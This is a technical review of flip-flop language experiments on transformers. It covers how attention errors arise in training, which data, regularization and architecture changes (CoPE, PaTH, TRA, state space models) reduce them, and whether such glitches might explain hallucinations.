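Attention and the layers that use its output learn at different speeds. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head network to detect whether a string contains a certain symbol. The head computes a weighted average of the symbols, and an output layer assigns a number to each symbol. In the ideal solution, all the attention goes to the target symbol, and only that symbol has a nonzero output number.

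The output numbers separated first. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and ordinary training of both parts, the target symbol's lead in attention reached 0.1 only at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. The softmax formula above, with the output numbers as the values $v_j$, explains the delay. If all symbols have the same number, $v_j - o$ is zero for each, and moving attention between symbols doesn't change the output. The attention scores get a useful signal only after the numbers differ.

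To test whether the order matters, Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the parts separately. The table gives the average accuracy on new strings over 50 runs:

| Training plan | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both parts together | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 |
| One step on attention, then the output layer | 0.76 |
| One step on the output layer, one on attention, then the output layer | 1.00 |

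They also proved that the attention-first plan fails for at least one target symbol if it starts from uniform attention, and that the output-first plan can reach any desired accuracy. In experiments on six tasks, the output-first plan matched ordinary training on five. On the sixth, in which two symbols both had to occur, it reached 93% accuracy and ordinary training reached 99%. That network had four heads, and some of them may have attended more to a target symbol from the start.

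The same formula applies to a flip-flop head, whose attention can't learn much until σ0 and σ1 have different values. The study helps explain when such a head starts to focus, but not whether it will settle on the latest write or an early one, because the occurrence task ignores order and its network has no position encoding.

Heads in deeper networks can also depend on each other during training. In a 24-layer network that Muşat trained on chains of four links, little happened for about 450 passes through the training data. Then the heads that follow the first link emerged abruptly, and later heads built on them to follow the remaining links. Training succeeded only when the loss rewarded every intermediate symbol. When it rewarded only the final symbol, all 64 networks failed on chains of three links, whether they had one layer or eight.

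The written flip-flop language has a milder version of this problem. In the Proposition 2 construction, layer 1 marks the bits that belong to writes, but the clean mode rewards only layer 2's final answers. This may be one reason some two-layer networks failed to learn even ordinary strings.

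## Training changes that reduce the errors: data, scale and regularization

Liu and colleagues tried several hundred changes to training to lower the glitch rate while keeping the transformer's basic design. Adding the rare strings to the training data helped by far the most, but even that didn't reliably produce networks without errors.

### How the comparison worked

Because results vary so much between runs, the 10,625 networks include 500 runs of the unchanged baseline and at least 25 of every other setting. The study therefore tested at most 405 alternatives. Each network has separate glitch rates for the sparse and dense sets. At about 10 minutes per run, the study took roughly 1,800 GPU-hours.

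The best of 500 baseline runs will usually look better than the best of 25 runs of an equally good setting, so comparing quartiles is fairer than comparing best runs.

### Training on the rare strings

The most effective change was to train on an equal mixture of three flip-flop languages. The paper's main text lists them as FFL(0.9), FFL(0.98) and FFL(0.1), but the appendix lists FFL(0.8) instead of FFL(0.9). The appendix is probably right, since the study uses FFL(0.8) everywhere else. The difference has little effect on the rare strings, which come almost entirely from the other two languages.

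Arithmetic from the definitions shows how much the mixture changes what a network sees in a standard run of 160,000 strings:

| Expected number in training | FFL(0.8) | Ten times as much FFL(0.8) | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads after 100 or more instructions without a write | 70 | 700 | 50,000 |
| Reads after 140 or more instructions without a write | fewer than 1 | 8 | 28,000 |
| Strings with more than 80 writes | 0 | 0 | 53,000 |

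With the mixture, the baseline network consistently made far fewer errors on all three languages. The team found no errors in 6 of 25 runs. Training for longer, on new or repeated strings, reduced the share of runs that did unusually badly.

The paper's conclusion goes further and claims that only recurrence and training on "longer-tailed data" work "perfectly". The claim is true of the LSTM, but 19 of the 25 mixture runs made at least one error. The six error-free runs may not be perfect either. If all 25 networks had the same glitch rate and made errors independently, a rate of about 1 in 490,000 would produce an average of 1.4 errors per network over the roughly 700,000 sparse and dense reads. Each network would then have a 24% chance of making no errors, which matches six runs out of 25. The real networks probably didn't share one rate, but six error-free runs are consistent with all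 25 making rare errors.

The mixture has equal numbers of each type of string, but a dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse one 3.5. As a result, about 79% of the reads in the mixture with FFL(0.8) come from dense strings and only 2.4% from sparse ones. If the training loss averages over reads, it gives the long gaps very little weight. A mixture with more sparse strings might do better.

With the mixture, the sparse and dense test sets are no longer out-of-distribution, so a good score on them shows only that a transformer can learn strings of a kind it has seen often. The LSTM did well on both sets after training only on FFL(0.8).

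### More data, more steps and larger networks

Liu and colleagues also trained for 3 and 10 times as many steps, either on new FFL(0.8) strings or by looping over the same strings. Both versions lowered errors on sparse strings but raised them on dense strings. The gains were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the mixture.

More training strings from the same language add rare cases very slowly. Under FFL(0.8), a gap between writes becomes 0.9 times as likely with each added instruction, so ten times as much data lengthens the longest gap likely to appear in training by only about 22 instructions. It also raises the largest number of writes in any training string from about 50 to about 53, still less than half the average number in a dense string.

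Training repeatedly on the same strings adds no rare cases, yet it helped on the sparse set. That part of the gain must come from longer optimization, perhaps because the network trains several times on the 70 or so long gaps in its data.

Larger networks did not reliably help either, as the comparison of the 64 sizes showed. Liu and colleagues call scaling "no panacea" in the slides of a February 2025 talk, but add that wider networks are more stable to train.

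### Weight decay and dropout

Regularization methods discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Liu and colleagues tested the two most common ones, along with the attention-sharpening losses.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the optimizer used here, each weight w first becomes

$$w\,(1 - \eta\lambda)$$

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, and then receives its usual update. The baseline already uses λ = 0.1. With its learning rate schedule, a weight that received no other updates would lose about 14% of its size over a run, so this is a mild pull toward zero. Other strengths had some influence on the errors, but none removed them.

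Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training and scales up the rest to compensate, but the network uses all of them at test time. Liu and colleagues applied it separately to the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input tokens. Embedding dropout with a probability of 0.5 cut the errors on sparse strings by about two orders of magnitude, one of the largest effects in the study that didn't involve new data.

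The paper doesn't explain why embedding dropout reduces the errors. One possibility is that it forces the attention heads to learn a larger gap between the score of the latest write and the scores of ignored tokens. If half of the 512 numbers in each embedding are set to zero at random, the latest write's score fluctuates from one training string to the next, and a network with only a small gap would often fail. The larger gap might then survive a longer distance. Measuring the gaps in networks trained with and without embedding dropout would test this.

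### Losses that sharpen attention

Attention sharpening adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{reads}} + \lambda\,\overline{R(\alpha)}$$

Here $L_{\text{reads}}$ is the ordinary loss on the reads, R(α) is a penalty on the attention weights of a head, the bar means an average over all heads, and λ sets the strength. The three penalties are the entropy of the weights, the negative of their 2-norm (or Euclidean norm) and the negative of the largest weight (the max-norm). All three favour a single dominant token, but they judge the cases in between differently:

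| How a head spreads its weight | Entropy | 2-norm | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on each of two tokens | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 90% on one token, the rest evenly over 99 others | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Evenly over 100 tokens | 4.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The entropy penalty is slightly lower for a tie between two tokens than for a clear winner with a thin tail, while both norm penalties are much lower for the clear winner. For a flip-flop, a tie between writes of opposite bits is a serious problem, but a thin tail over ignored tokens is usually harmless. The norms therefore seem better suited to the task, though the penalties also differ in how strongly they sharpen attention at each stage of training.

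The team tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 30, with linear and oscillating schedules starting at step 0, 2,000 or 5,000. A late start lets the network first learn the task with soft attention. The best settings reduced errors by about a factor of ten and helped most on sparse strings. None of the penalties depends on which token gets the attention weight, so a head can satisfy them by attending sharply to the wrong write, as some of the one-layer heads did.

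A newer result also suggests that sharp attention alone is not enough. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) studies language models that train on abstract, rule-generated data before other tasks. After one model trained on a stack task and then a search task, five of its eight heads had an attention entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to an even spread over roughly two tokens, and the other three had about 3.0, or roughly 20 tokens. Generic sharpening of attention did not bring the same benefits as training on the abstract data. These tasks differ from the flip-flop, but the finding fits the idea that heads must learn where to attend as well as how sharply.

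### Position encodings, optimizer settings and temperature

Liu and colleagues compared a learned position encoding with sinusoidal, rotary and ALiBi encodings, and with no encoding at all. Among the changes that kept the FFL(0.8) data, encodings with no trainable parameters gave the largest improvement on dense strings, but they had no clear benefit on sparse ones. In tests by Opper and colleagues, the fixed rotary encoding likewise did far better on dense strings than the two learned ones. The network with no encoding did worst of all, so the improvement came from a fixed position signal and not merely from removing the trained one.

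There was no significant difference from varying the learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.003, or from changing the two AdamW parameters that control how long the optimizer averages over past gradients.

Changing the softmax temperature mostly made the errors worse. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure on a different task, in which a transformer must infer a numerical relationship from examples in its input. Attention became too concentrated when the test inputs came from a new distribution. Flattening it in an already trained model reduced accuracy on both old and new distributions, and training a model with flatter attention from the start didn't restore accuracy either. In both cases, adjusting the sharpness of attention didn't make up for failing to give the right token the highest score.

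### The trade-off between sparse and dense strings

Most changes that helped on one of the two sets did little for the other or made it worse. Liu and colleagues found it extremely difficult to reliably beat the baseline on both without changing the training data. They got their best runs by tuning dropout, position encodings and scheduled sharpening together, but even the best of these networks still made errors.

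Two later papers that propose new position encodings also tested the standard rotary encoding on the flip-flop task. *PaTH Attention* (2025) used networks with a single layer, and *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) used networks with four layers and a test set with long gaps only. Their error rates, in percent, can be set beside those of Opper and colleagues:

| Source of the rotary result | Layers and width | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
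|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opper and colleagues (whole strings) | 4 layers, 256 | 0 | 27.2 | 0 |
| *PaTH Attention* | 1 layer, 64 | 6.9 | 40.3 | 0.01 |
| *Contextual Position Encoding* | 4 layers, 256 | 1.8 | 20.3 | not tested |

All three studies found that the networks were weak on sparse strings, and the two that tested dense strings found almost no errors there. The error rates depend on the training recipe as well as the network. Two of the studies used networks with the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but only one reached zero error on ordinary strings. A network that still errs on ordinary strings hasn't fully learned the task, so its errors on sparse strings are not purely glitches. An error rate of 40% is also not far from the 50% expected from random guessing.

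The simple one-head model from the discussion of position and content, with its bonus for writes and its penalty of r points per step of distance, shows how such a trade-off can arise. With the bonus fixed at 30, the choice of r decides which strings the head gets right:

| Penalty per step (r) | Longest gap at which the write still wins | Advantage of the later of two adjacent writes |
|---|---|---|
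| 0.12 | 250 steps | 1.13 times the weight |
| 0.30 | 100 steps | 1.35 times the weight |
| 0.69 | 43 steps | 2 times the weight |

Training changes that lower r help with long gaps but hurt in strings with many competing writes, and changes that raise r do the opposite. Only a larger bonus helps with both. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, and the mixture improved both sets at once.

In their talk, Liu and colleagues attribute dense errors to diluted attention and sparse errors to position outweighing content. The results for sharpening don't fit this pairing well. Sharpening directly counters dilution, so it should mainly help on dense strings, but its largest gains were on sparse ones. A network trained to concentrate its attention may learn a larger bonus for writes. The two causes may also be more closely connected than the pairing suggests, a possibility raised in the 2023 paper.

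### When the rare cases are not known in advance

The mixture works because the experimenters knew that the probability of an ignore instruction was the parameter to change, and in which direction. They then tested the networks on languages from the mixture, so the result doesn't show how the networks would handle other kinds of rare string, such as one with a hundred writes in its first half and none in its second. Such a string would almost never occur in training, because each string in the mixture comes from a single language.

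The property of the training data that needs to vary may differ by task. The talk gives the example of parity, where a transformer must say whether a string of 40 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network can count the ones with uniform attention and let the feed-forward layer memorize which counts are odd. If ones and zeros are equally likely in training, only about 1 string in 1,500 has fewer than 10 or more than 30 ones, so the network never learns the answers for these unusual counts and fails on them. Varying the share of ones in the training strings would fix this, but varying the gaps between them would not.

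Adding a few examples of the rare kind to the training set may reduce the errors considerably. The talk mentions this method, called "priming", which earlier work used for arithmetic, but gives no flip-flop numbers. A rough calculation suggests it could help. If 1% of the 160,000 training strings came from FFL(0.98), a run would contain about 1,500 reads after gaps of 100 or more instructions, about 20 times as many as now. Choosing these examples still requires knowing that long gaps are the problem.

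A more general approach is to vary something during training that could matter, which doesn't require knowing which cases will be rare. One method gives each training string a random set of position labels from a larger range, sorted in increasing order, so that the same number of tokens can span very different distances. In tests by Opper and colleagues, networks trained this way got 87% of sparse strings and 13% of dense strings fully right, compared with 91% and 27% for ordinary learned positions. Results varied widely between runs, so the method may not be worse than learned positions, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

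How much coverage is enough depends on how reliable the model must be. Liu and colleagues ask in the talk whether every read needs to be right, and suggest that this matters most where safety or robustness is a priority. Even a glitch rate of 1 in 490,000, the rate that would explain the mixture results if all the networks were alike, would cause at least one wrong read in about 87% of computations that relied on a million independent reads.

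## Architectures built to avoid the errors: new attention mechanisms and recurrent layers

In a standard attention head, each ignored token moves the last write one step further back, so a head that favours recent tokens gives that write a lower score. Several teams have redesigned attention so that how much the intervening tokens count depends on their content. Others have returned to recurrent layers, which overwrite a fixed-size memory and so don't need to search for the last write. Both approaches have produced networks that make few or no errors on flip-flop test sets, though the tests differ in size and strictness.

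### Counting only the relevant tokens

*Contextual Position Encoding*, from a team at Meta, replaces the distance between two tokens with a count of the relevant tokens between them. The method, CoPE for short, first computes a gate for each pair of a query i and an earlier key j:

$$g_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The position of token j is the sum of the gates from j up to i:

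$$p_{ij} = \sum_{s=j}^{i} g_{is}$$

The network learns a vector e[p] for each whole number p and interpolates between neighbouring vectors when p is a fraction. The score is then $q_i \cdot (k_j + e[p_{ij}])$. If every gate were 1, this would be an ordinary encoding of relative distance.

Suppose that a head in the pure flip-flop task sets the gates to 1 for writes and 0 for no-ops. For a query at the last input, the positions are:

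| Input | σ1 | ⊥ | σ0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CoPE position | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The latest write is at position 1 no matter how many no-ops follow it, so the head can favour position 1. The bonus that separates writes from no-ops doesn't have to grow with the gap.

A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, however. If each ignored token had a gate of 0.01, 500 ignored tokens would add 5 to the count, and the latest write would appear at position 6. This may be one reason CoPE reduced the errors without eliminating them. In networks with 4 layers, 4 heads and a width of 256, it made almost no errors on ordinary strings and erred on 4.9% of tests with long gaps, compared with 20.3% for the rotary encoding and 21.7% for an encoding of absolute position. Each figure is an average over three runs.

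CoPE's advantage depended on the size of the network. It had a lower error rate on long gaps than the rotary encoding in six of the eight sizes the team tried. But with 4 layers, 4 heads and a width of 128, CoPE's error rate was 33.2% and the rotary encoding's was 8.9%. The team doesn't report the spread between runs for the smaller networks, so some of these differences may be noise.

The same experiments included a network with hard attention and an absolute position encoding. It got about half of the answers wrong even on ordinary strings, no better than guessing.

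### Forget gates, stick-breaking and subtraction

The design in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) borrows the forget gate of recurrent networks. Each head computes one gate $f_s$ between 0 and 1 from the vector at each position s. The score is

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \sum_{s=j+1}^{i} \log f_s$$

where d is the width of the head. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every token between the key and the query can lower the key's score. If all gates have the same fixed value, the penalty grows evenly with distance, as in ALiBi. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) moves the gates outside the exponential, which shows that each one simply multiplies the attention weight of everything before it.

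This suits a flip-flop, because a gate near 0 at each write and near 1 everywhere else would suppress all tokens before the latest write. The write itself would keep its score, because the sum starts one position after it. The Forgetting Transformer's gates depend on the content of the intervening tokens, although Opper and colleagues describe it as using ordinary relative distance. Their two-layer version may therefore have failed because training didn't find the right gates, rather than because the design forces a trade-off between position and content.

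The ignored tokens remain in the softmax. Suppose a write has a content score of 2 and a gate of 0.05, and a no-op has a content score of −1 and a gate of 0.999. After 250 no-ops, the latest write gets only about 7% of the attention weight. The network can still answer correctly if the value matrix discards the no-ops, or if training increases the difference between the content scores.

Stick-breaking attention assigns weights without softmax. It moves back from the current token, and each token takes a fraction of the attention that is left. If writes take nearly all of what is left and other tokens take almost none, the latest write gets almost all the weight and older writes share the tiny remainder. Differential attention computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other to cancel the weight on irrelevant tokens. It uses the usual rotary encoding for distance.

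### Keys that later tokens can erase

In *PaTH Attention*, the tokens between a key and a query transform the key's contribution to the score. Each token t has a matrix

$$H_t = I - \beta_t\, w_t w_t^{\top}$$

in which $w_t$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta_t$ a number between 0 and 2, both computed from the input. Multiplying a vector by $H_t$ changes only its component along $w_t$. That component stays the same when β is 0, disappears when β is 1, and nearly reverses when β is close to 2. The score of key j for query i is

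$$k_j^{\top}\,(H_{j+1} H_{j+2} \cdots H_i)\, q_i$$

The paper's proof that two layers can solve the flip-flop task uses the erasing case. Layer 1 connects each bit with its instruction. In layer 2, the keys of all written bits point in the same direction, and each written bit erases that direction from all earlier keys. Other tokens don't change the keys. The latest written bit therefore scores n, the maximum length, while every earlier one scores 0.

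The gap in attention score between the latest write and competing tokens no longer depends on how close together they are. By the softmax formula, a lead of 10.8 would give the latest write 99% of the attention weight in a sequence of 512 tokens. The Proposition 2 network has to separate neighbouring writes by position, so it needs a scale of about 2,400 to reach the same weight.

In the experiments, one layer with two heads and a width of 64 was enough. The table shows the error rates in percent, including the rotary baseline:

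| Design | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6.9 | 40.3 | 0.01 |
| Stick-breaking | 9.6 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3 | 36.3 | 0 |
| PaTH | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

An error rate of 0.0001% is one error in a million reads. The standard sparse set has only about 354,000 reads, so this figure must come from a larger set or an average over several runs.

None of the three baselines had fully learned the ordinary task, and their errors look like those of networks with a short memory. Calculating from the definitions, a network that finds the latest read or write only among the preceding 9 instructions, and otherwise guesses, would get about 6.5% of ordinary reads and 41% of sparse reads wrong, with almost no errors on dense strings. These error rates are very close to the rotary results, although the other two baselines fit less well. The table therefore shows that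 PaTH can do with one small layer what the others could not, but not how the others would do with more layers.

PaTH computes $w_t$ with a short convolution that mixes in neighbouring tokens, so the matrix at a bit can depend on the instruction before it. This could be why one layer was enough in practice, although the proof uses two.

PaTH multiplies many matrices together, and the product can become unstable in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team had to keep β away from 2. In tests with heads of width 64, PaTH ran somewhat slower than rotary attention but faster than the Forgetting Transformer.

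### Removing keys and measuring distance among the rest

Opper and colleagues proposed threshold relative attention (TRA) to address the conflict between content and position. TRA removes every key whose content score is zero or below, then measures distance only among the remaining keys.

Take the pure sequence σ1, ⊥, σ0, ⊥, with invented content scores of 2 for a write and −1 for a no-op. The rows are the queries and the columns are the keys that each query can see:

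$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & & & \\ 2 & -1 & & \\ 2 & -1 & 2 & \\ 2 & -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A ReLU function first turns every negative score into 0, and the head then discards all keys with a score of 0. Both no-ops drop out. In each row, the head counts the remaining keys from right to left, which gives the distances

$$\bar{D} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & & & \\ 1 & \cdot & & \\ 2 & \cdot & 1 & \\ 2 & \cdot & 1 & \cdot \end{pmatrix}$$

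where a dot marks a discarded key. Each query also computes a number $\delta_i$ between 0 and 1 from its own vector, and a key at distance D gets a penalty of D log $\delta_i$. With a δ of 0.05, one step costs about 3 points. In the last row, the σ0 ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and the σ1 with 2 − 6 = −4. Softmax over the surviving keys gives these weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & & & \\ 1 & 0 & & \\ 0.05 & 0 & 0.95 & \\ 0.05 & 0 & 0.95 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

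Adding 250 no-ops at the end would leave the weights on the two writes unchanged, because none of the no-ops' keys would pass the threshold. Additional older writes hardly matter either. Each step back multiplies the weight by 0.05, so all the older writes together get at most 5.3% of the latest write's weight. If no key passes the threshold, the head outputs zero.

The head still has to learn content scores with the right sign. But the sign doesn't depend on distance, so a rule learned on short gaps also applies to long ones.

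### Nine designs on the same test

Opper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025, compared TRA with eight other designs. The comparison includes the standard encodings whose results appear above, with the same four-layer networks, four runs per design and scoring by whole strings. All nine designs averaged 100% on ordinary strings. On rare strings, TRA was the only design with a perfect average on both sets:

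| Design | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15 ± 0.0 | 99.97 ± 0.1 |
| Rotary | 100 ± 0.0 | 72.82 ± 1.27 |
| Differential attention (with rotary) | 100 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 6.73 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100 ± 0.0 | 93.4 ± 4.21 |
| CoPE | 100 ± 0.0 | 95.1 ± 4.4 |
| TRA | 100 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.0 |

The three designs missing from this table use learned positions, learned distances or random position labels, and they did poorly on dense strings.

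The CoPE accuracy on sparse strings, 95.1% with a spread of 4.4, should be treated with some caution. It is exactly 100% minus the 4.9% error rate that *Contextual Position Encoding* reports, with the same spread, for a network of the same size. If Opper and colleagues took the number from that paper, it comes from three runs with a different training recipe and possibly a different way of counting errors.

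The two proposed causes of the errors are attention weight that leaks to irrelevant tokens and the way heads measure distance. Differential attention addresses only the first, and it raised the sparse score by only 5 points over the rotary encoding, less than its own spread between runs. The Forgetting Transformer and CoPE keep every token in the softmax but let content influence distance, and they did much better on sparse strings. So in networks of this kind, the way heads measure distance probably accounts for most of the sparse errors.

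The network without a position encoding has a near-perfect sparse score, which fits this reading because the network has no explicit distance penalty that could favour a recent no-op over an old write.

It is harder to tell how much removing irrelevant tokens adds. TRA's threshold may explain its lead of 5 to 7 points over the Forgetting Transformer and CoPE, but the three designs also compute distance differently. Testing a version of TRA that removes keys but counts ordinary distance would separate the effects of the two changes. The dense strings can't show any gain from removal, since the rotary encoding already got them all right.

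### Flip-Flops++

Because the best designs were so close on the original task, the same team built Flip-Flops++, the harder test on which the standard encodings were much better at finding the first occurrence of a trigger than the last. An instruction at the start of each input sets which occurrence counts and whether the network must return the symbol just before or just after it. The newer designs did as follows, in average percentage of correct answers over four runs:

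| Design | After first | Before first | After last | Before last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential attention | 92.0 | 93.5 | 27.7 | 23.3 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 51.7 | 57.8 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| CoPE | 100 | 100 | 89.5 | 91.3 |
| TRA | 95.6 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Differential attention has the same weakness as the rotary encoding it is built on. The Forgetting Transformer, which got 93% of the sparse flip-flop strings right, fell to between 52% and 76%. CoPE and TRA, which both count only some of the tokens, did best.

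TRA does well on first occurrences even though its penalty always favours the most recent of the surviving keys. This may be because a network with several layers can check, at each trigger, whether another trigger came before it, and a later layer can then look for the one trigger that had no predecessor. The team's attention maps cover only the original task, so this explanation is untested.

TRA also did far better than the other designs at copying. The team trained networks to copy strings of up to 50 symbols from an alphabet of 10. On strings of 200 to 300 symbols, TRA copied 98% of the strings without an error, while no other design copied more than 4%.

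### Results on ordinary text

A design that solves flip-flops could still be worse at language. Opper and colleagues checked this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens, using networks of about 100 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. With the window of 128 tokens used in training, the results were:

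| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Differential attention | 29.46 ± 0.12 |
| TRA | 30.04 ± 0.32 |
| Rotary | 30.11 ± 0.04 |
| CoPE | 30.20 ± 0.09 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 30.30 ± 0.04 |
| The other four designs | 31.27 to 32.09 |

TRA performs about as well as the rotary encoding here, given the spread in its results. Differential attention had the best perplexity even though it failed on 22% of the sparse flip-flop strings. Perplexity on short windows is evidently a poor indicator of whether a network can solve flip-flops.

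Differences appeared as the window grew to 4,096 tokens, 32 times the training length. TRA and the Forgetting Transformer improved with the extra context, with TRA slightly ahead throughout. CoPE held steady up to about ten times the training length and then got worse, and most of the other designs deteriorated quickly. This resembles the pattern on the synthetic tasks, though current models are trained on windows much longer than 128 tokens.

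The PaTH team trained larger models, with 760 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 19.01 for rotary encoding, 18.33 for the Forgetting Transformer, 18.03 for PaTH and 17.35 for PaTH combined with forget gates. These models used windows of 4,096 tokens, so their perplexities aren't comparable to those of Opper and colleagues.

### Comparing results between papers

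The flip-flop scores are no easier to compare. The Forgetting Transformer has a sparse error of 36.3% in the PaTH paper but fails on only 6.6% of sparse strings in the comparison by Opper and colleagues. Judged by the metric alone, the second figure should be higher, because a single wrong read makes the whole string count as a failure. But the PaTH experiments used one layer of width 64, while the comparison used four layers of width 256. Opper and colleagues also trained for about 20,000 steps with 64 strings each, or roughly 1.3 million strings, eight times as many as in the 2023 baseline runs.

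TRA's perfect scores also don't rule out errors. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the glitch rate within each run, but four runs put only a weak limit on the share of runs that have errors. If half of all TRA runs had errors, the chance that four runs would all be perfect is about 6%. At 95% confidence, four perfect runs are compatible with errors in up to 53% of runs. Liu and colleagues trained their LSTM 100 times, which limits its failure rate to about 3%.

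### State space models and other recurrent layers

The LSTM made no errors, so newer recurrent layers might avoid them too. State space models such as Mamba update their memory linearly, which lets hardware process long sequences in parallel. They are closely related to some of the attention designs above. Without the exponential and the normalization, PaTH's attention becomes a linear recurrent network, and the Forgetting Transformer's gates resemble those of Mamba-2.

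Theory favours state space models on this task, and *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* tested the theory on 27 formal languages. Mamba learned all the star-free languages in the set and also handled longer strings than those in training. The flip-flop language is star-free, so this result fits the theory. Transformers had more mixed results and sometimes failed on longer strings even for star-free languages. Mamba did poorly on all the regular languages that aren't star-free. On languages that require counting, it was perfect at the training lengths but did worse than transformers on longer strings.

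*On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) found similar limits when it trained several kinds of network to imitate automata on sequences of up to 40 inputs and tested them on sequences of up to 500. No standard design, whether a simple recurrent network, a transformer or Mamba, generalized perfectly on all the tasks. On an arithmetic task, the best of 96 Mamba runs reached 91.6% accuracy at the training lengths, and its accuracy first dropped below 99% at a length of 22. Recurrence alone is not enough for every automaton, although a flip-flop needs very little recurrence.

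*mGRADE* (2025) combines a small recurrent gate with convolutions that look back by fixed delays. Under its strict definition, a model has learned a flip-flop language only if a linear classifier can identify every legal next symbol from the model's output at every step. The legal symbols are the stored bit after a read, both bits after a write or an ignore, and all three instructions after a bit. In contrast, the clean mode in most flip-flop experiments checks only the answers to reads.

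In Zhou's experiments, very small Mamba-2 networks (width 16) solved the standard task at their training lengths but made a few errors on strings up to twice as long.

### Restoring an overwritten bit

A standard flip-flop never needs an old value again, so overwriting is the ideal way to solve it. Zhou's April 2026 task, the UNDO Flip-Flop, removes this advantage. A write puts a bit on top of a stack, an undo removes the top bit, and a read must return whichever bit is then on top. An example with seven instructions shows the rules:

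| Instruction | Write 1 | Write 0 | Ignore | Write 1 | Undo | Ignore | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The answer is 0. Zhou's other examples of this demand are spoken self-corrections and reasoning that abandons an intermediate conclusion. An undo is legal only if the stack holds more than one bit. In training, writes and undos each made up 5% of the instructions.

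Neither size of network learned the task perfectly, even after 100 passes through the training data. Accuracy, counting whole strings, was:

| Network | Training lengths (up to 50 tokens) | 51 to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 95.95% | 79.10% |
| Two layers | 98.55% | 87.35% |

For the two-layer network, the drop on longer strings was 11.2 points, compared with less than one point on the standard task.

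Zhou blames the failures on a shortcut, flipping the current bit at an undo. The shortcut gives the wrong answer after "write 1, write 1, undo", where the bit should stay 1. The main evidence for this explanation is the stress test that the two-layer network failed with 41.10% accuracy. Each test string contains eleven writes and then ten undos, so the correct answer is the first bit written.

Flipping doesn't fully explain the 41% score. Ten flips cancel out and return the eleventh bit. If the written bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the eleventh bit matches the first bit 50% of the time, and any other rule that ignores the first bit would also score 50%. The network got 552 of roughly 1,340 strings right, which is too few to be chance. Either the bits in the test were not independent, or the network's answer depended on the first bit in the wrong direction.

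Zhou also examined the 552 strings that the network got right. In 38.04% of them, the answer was sensitive to changes in bits that the undos had already discarded, which a working stack would ignore. Only 2.17% showed signs that the network had lost access to the older bits. Zhou concludes that the network stores the history but fails to retrieve it. Testing only correct answers weakens this conclusion, because a network that had lost the first bit would be more likely to answer incorrectly, and the 59% of strings it got wrong were not tested.

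### What recurrence costs

The memory that makes flip-flops easy for a recurrent network has a fixed size, which limits what the network can recall. The LSTM in the 2023 study carries 256 numbers from one step to the next. At 32 bits each, they can hold at most 8,192 bits, enough for a random string of 2,048 symbols from an alphabet of 16. In practice the limit would be much lower, because reaching that maximum would require the network to use every bit of every number. A transformer keeps a key and a value for each earlier token, so its memory grows with the input.

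Zhou cites earlier work in which state space models were worse than transformers at copying exactly from long contexts. *PaTH Attention* describes a related weakness in linear recurrent networks. They are better than standard transformers at some tasks that require tracking a changing state, but they can't reliably do associative recall, such as finding the value that belongs to a given name, in contexts of arbitrary length.

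Attention designs with content-dependent distance are meant to keep both abilities. The PaTH experiments tested 760-million-parameter models on a phone book lookup, in which any entry in the context might be needed. With 4,000 tokens of context, the rotary model scored 15.6, PaTH alone 20.8 and the Forgetting Transformer 38.5. PaTH combined with forget gates scored 93.8, and still scored 66.6 with 8,000 tokens, twice its training length. But these designs have to store the keys and values of every token, as standard transformers do, and also compute the extra distance terms.

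## Whether attention glitches explain hallucinations in language models

The designs that avoid flip-flop errors cost extra computation or give up some ability to recall. That price is easier to justify if similar errors also occur when a language model processes ordinary text. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that they do, and that they cause some closed-domain hallucinations. The hypothesis combines three claims:

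1. Language models contain internal parts that work like flip-flops. They store an item and return its latest version when the model needs it.
2. These parts fail now and then, because the training text contained too few of the rare sequences that would have forced an exact solution.
3. The failures surface in the output as statements that contradict the text in the prompt.

The team proposed in 2023 that attention glitches might explain hallucinations, but didn't test the idea. They wrote that confirming or refuting it was far outside the scope of their paper, because researchers can't easily trace a language model's internal computations and don't control what it trained on.

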